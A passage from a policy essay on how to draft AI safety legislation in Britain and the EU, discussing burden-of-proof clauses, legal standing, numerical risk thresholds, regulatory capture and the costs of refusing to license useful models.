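If the statute expressly banned considering cost, the agency would not have to rely on judges to infer a ban, as they did in the clean air case, or to defer to the agency's own reading of the law, which they no longer have to do after *Loper Bright*. The ban would also limit the White House, because presidents since 1981 have ordered agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules only as far as the law allows.

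The word order in the first sentence matters. Under a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule on nuclear materials, the Commission will not issue a licence if it "finds" an unreasonable risk to the public. Read alone, that rule would not stop the Commission from licensing something whose danger nobody had measured, because it could not find a risk without evidence. Requiring a positive finding of safety, as in *Power Reactor*, avoids this problem.

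Under the Constitution, a plaintiff in a federal court must show an injury, even if Congress writes that "any person may sue". The statute should therefore name some people who could probably meet that test. A rival developer that had paid for costly safeguards could point to lost sales if the agency licensed an unsafe competitor, though the rival's interests might differ from the public's. State governments might also qualify, since in 2007 the Supreme Court allowed Massachusetts to sue over climate change, partly because it was a state. Courts also presume that they cannot review an agency's failure to act. To overcome that presumption, the statute should say when the agency must suspend a licence, rather than only allowing it to do so.

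ControlAI proposes an independent American agency outside the Commerce Department, with its own permanent statute, which would be harder to change than the present centre's mandate. But the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal, so the removal rule in subsection (10) might not survive. If it didn't, requiring the agency to refuse by default would matter more, because a new head would have to make and defend a safety finding before approving anything.

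### A version for the European Union

The EU already has an AI Act whose purposes include both safety and innovation, so legislators could amend that Act instead of starting again:

> The high level of protection in Article 1 is a minimum. Measures to support innovation or the uptake of AI shall not reduce it. The Commission shall allow a general-purpose model with systemic risk onto the market only after it has ascertained that the model meets the required safety level.

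"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models. The second sentence adapts the 2026 amendment that safeguards the "overall" level of protection, but drops that weak word.

The clause also needs a basis in the EU treaties. The treaty article on the single market, on which the AI Act mainly rests, requires the Commission to start from a high level of protection when it proposes rules on health and safety. The preamble should cite this requirement to help defend the ranking if a developer argues that a market law must put the market first. The courts would still test whether the limit is proportionate, but an evidence-based threshold would be easier to defend than a ban on all added risk.

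Training and internal use would be harder to include. The Act excludes most research and testing before a model reaches the market, and a rule for a model that nobody sells looks less like a market measure. In 2000 the EU Court of Justice annulled a directive banning most tobacco advertising because much of the ban did not improve the single market. Legislators could argue that different national rules on training would distort competition between developers, but they would need evidence.

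The ranking must also bind the Commission, because the AI Office is part of it. A separate agency would be further from the Commission's work on competitiveness, though EU case law limits how much discretion legislators can give an agency. The public's right to sue is much narrower than in Britain, since people can usually challenge an EU decision addressed to someone else only if it affects them directly and individually. Under EU environmental law, however, campaign groups can ask an institution to review its own decision and then challenge the reply in court. An AI law could allow the same for safety decisions.

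### The difficulty of fixing a threshold

The most serious objection to the model clause is that nobody knows how to fill in Schedule 1. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk first among the gaps in British law. According to Rough, there is still disagreement about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

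A legislature could try to borrow the risk limit used in the British nuclear industry, where a plant should not expose any member of the public to a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year. If an AI disaster would kill everyone, each person's risk of death is the same as the probability of the disaster, so this limit would allow a probability of 0.01% a year. But if the disaster would kill one person in a hundred at random, the limit would allow a 1% chance each year of about 700,000 deaths in Britain, which few people would call safe. A limit on each person's risk does not account for how many people could die at once, so an AI limit would have to become stricter as the possible harm grew.

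*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would begin with categories instead of probabilities. It notes that officials sort nuclear facilities by hazard and attach safeguards to each category, while AI has "no common measuring stick". Within six months, federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for AI covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials would test these levels against real incidents.

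These categories would be easier to apply than a probability, but they mainly describe how much damage a model could do, and a regulator must also judge whether the safeguards will hold. ControlAI's British proposal addresses this by prohibiting any model whose developer cannot make a "robust safety case", an evidence-backed argument that the model is safe enough. Without a numerical threshold, how safe a model must be depends on how the regulator interprets "robust".

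The best reply is to use both methods. Schedule 1 could set a maximum probability and list the capabilities that trigger particular safeguards. A model without the required safeguards would fail. Before passing any other model, the body would still have to make its overall finding, because the tests might have missed something.

A numerical limit on risk would be useful even though experts mostly cannot tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.3%. The body would know from it whether Parliament wanted it to reject risks of one in ten or of one in a thousand, and people who disagree about small differences may still agree that a model is far from the limit. In closer cases, the burden of proof would usually decide the outcome. As long as measurement stayed poor, the body would refuse many models that were in fact safe, and their developers would have a strong reason to pay for better methods of measurement.

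### A regulator that defines safety down

Parliament can fix the limit, but the oversight body would still interpret the evidence. An official who wanted to approve a model could accept an optimistic estimate, and a court would probably defer to that decision. The ban on considering cost and the duty to give reasons cannot fully prevent this, because the official could give reasons that never mention cost.

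The oversight body would benefit from a second opinion on risk. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) suggests that the AI Security Institute could remain a separate source of expertise that informs an independent regulator, much as the National Cyber Security Centre advises on computer security. If the Institute found a higher risk than the oversight body did, the oversight body would have to explain the difference. ControlAI would instead turn the Institute into the regulator and create a board to set the thresholds, which would avoid duplication but remove that check.

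Developers might then share less with the Institute, so Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, recommends strict limits on sharing information between the two bodies. Those limits would weaken the Institute as a check on the regulator, because the Institute could not use evidence it had promised to keep private to contradict the regulator. Parliament could avoid the conflict by requiring a second assessment from testers with no voluntary relationship with the developer. The American framework would place independent examiners inside the companies. They would see far more than an outside tester, but after several years they might begin to think like the companies.

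### A later legislature

Parliament could override the model clause, as legislators did in the Tellico Dam and Chalk River cases. The clause can only stop weaker forms of change, such as a minister's order or an accidental conflict with another Act. Requiring the oversight body to publish its estimate of the extra risk would make it politically harder to relax the limit.

This weakness is also a reasonable safeguard, because the first limit may be badly wrong and elected legislators should be able to correct it. The clause would succeed if it made them do so openly, after seeing an estimate of the danger.

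A government could also bypass the oversight body. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 ministers proposed an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give the Government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If ministers gained such powers before Parliament created the body, subsection (14) might not apply to them, because they would not be acting in the body's place. The Act creating the body would then have to transfer those powers to it or extend the ranking to them.

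Cutting the body's budget would be a less visible way to weaken it. Refusing models by default gives some protection, because an understaffed body would approve fewer models and developers would join the calls to fund it properly. Developers might also press for a simpler test.

### The cost of refusing useful models

Even a threshold that works perfectly loses some benefits. In the invented example, restricted release is worth £2.2 billion less than full release after expected losses, if £200 billion is the right value for the disaster. If the developer could not prove that restricted release met the limit, the country would lose the other £5.8 billion as well. The lost benefits might include medical treatments or repairs to insecure software, so shareholders would not be the only people to lose out.

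The clause reduces this drawback, but does not remove it, by letting the body permit restricted uses and grant temporary permissions where a model would directly protect life. Parliament would accept the remaining drawback in return for protection against a disaster that money could not repair, and against the risk that estimates of that disaster might be far too low. That choice is defensible, but ministers should not tell the public that it has no drawbacks.

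Refusal is harder to defend if it prevents very little harm. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the Commons committee described them as beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Ritchie discusses the argument that Britain should therefore welcome their models, since a virus designed with an American model could spread to Britain anyway, and access to the model might help Britain find a cure. He replies that attack is often easier than defence. Someone whose virus fails can try again, but a vaccine that does not work at once leaves people unprotected. Wider access to the model could also help criminals in Britain. He adds that a regulator need not block every foreign model, and that the power to refuse would strengthen Britain's position in negotiations with developers and other governments.

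This reply is persuasive for a model that Britain could keep out, but less so for one that anyone can download. Suppose another country has already allowed the full release of the model in the example, and a British refusal would cut the worldwide risk only from 1% to 0.95%. The refusal would prevent an expected loss of £100 million but give up £10 billion. If Schedule 1 counted only the risk that a British release added, the model would pass easily. But developers would then learn to release abroad first and apply in Britain afterwards.

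Schedule 1 could count only the added risk when someone unconnected with the applicant had already published the model's weights, and the full risk in every other case. A developer could then gain nothing from its own earlier release, and a British company would not have to avoid a model that its competitors and any criminals could already download.
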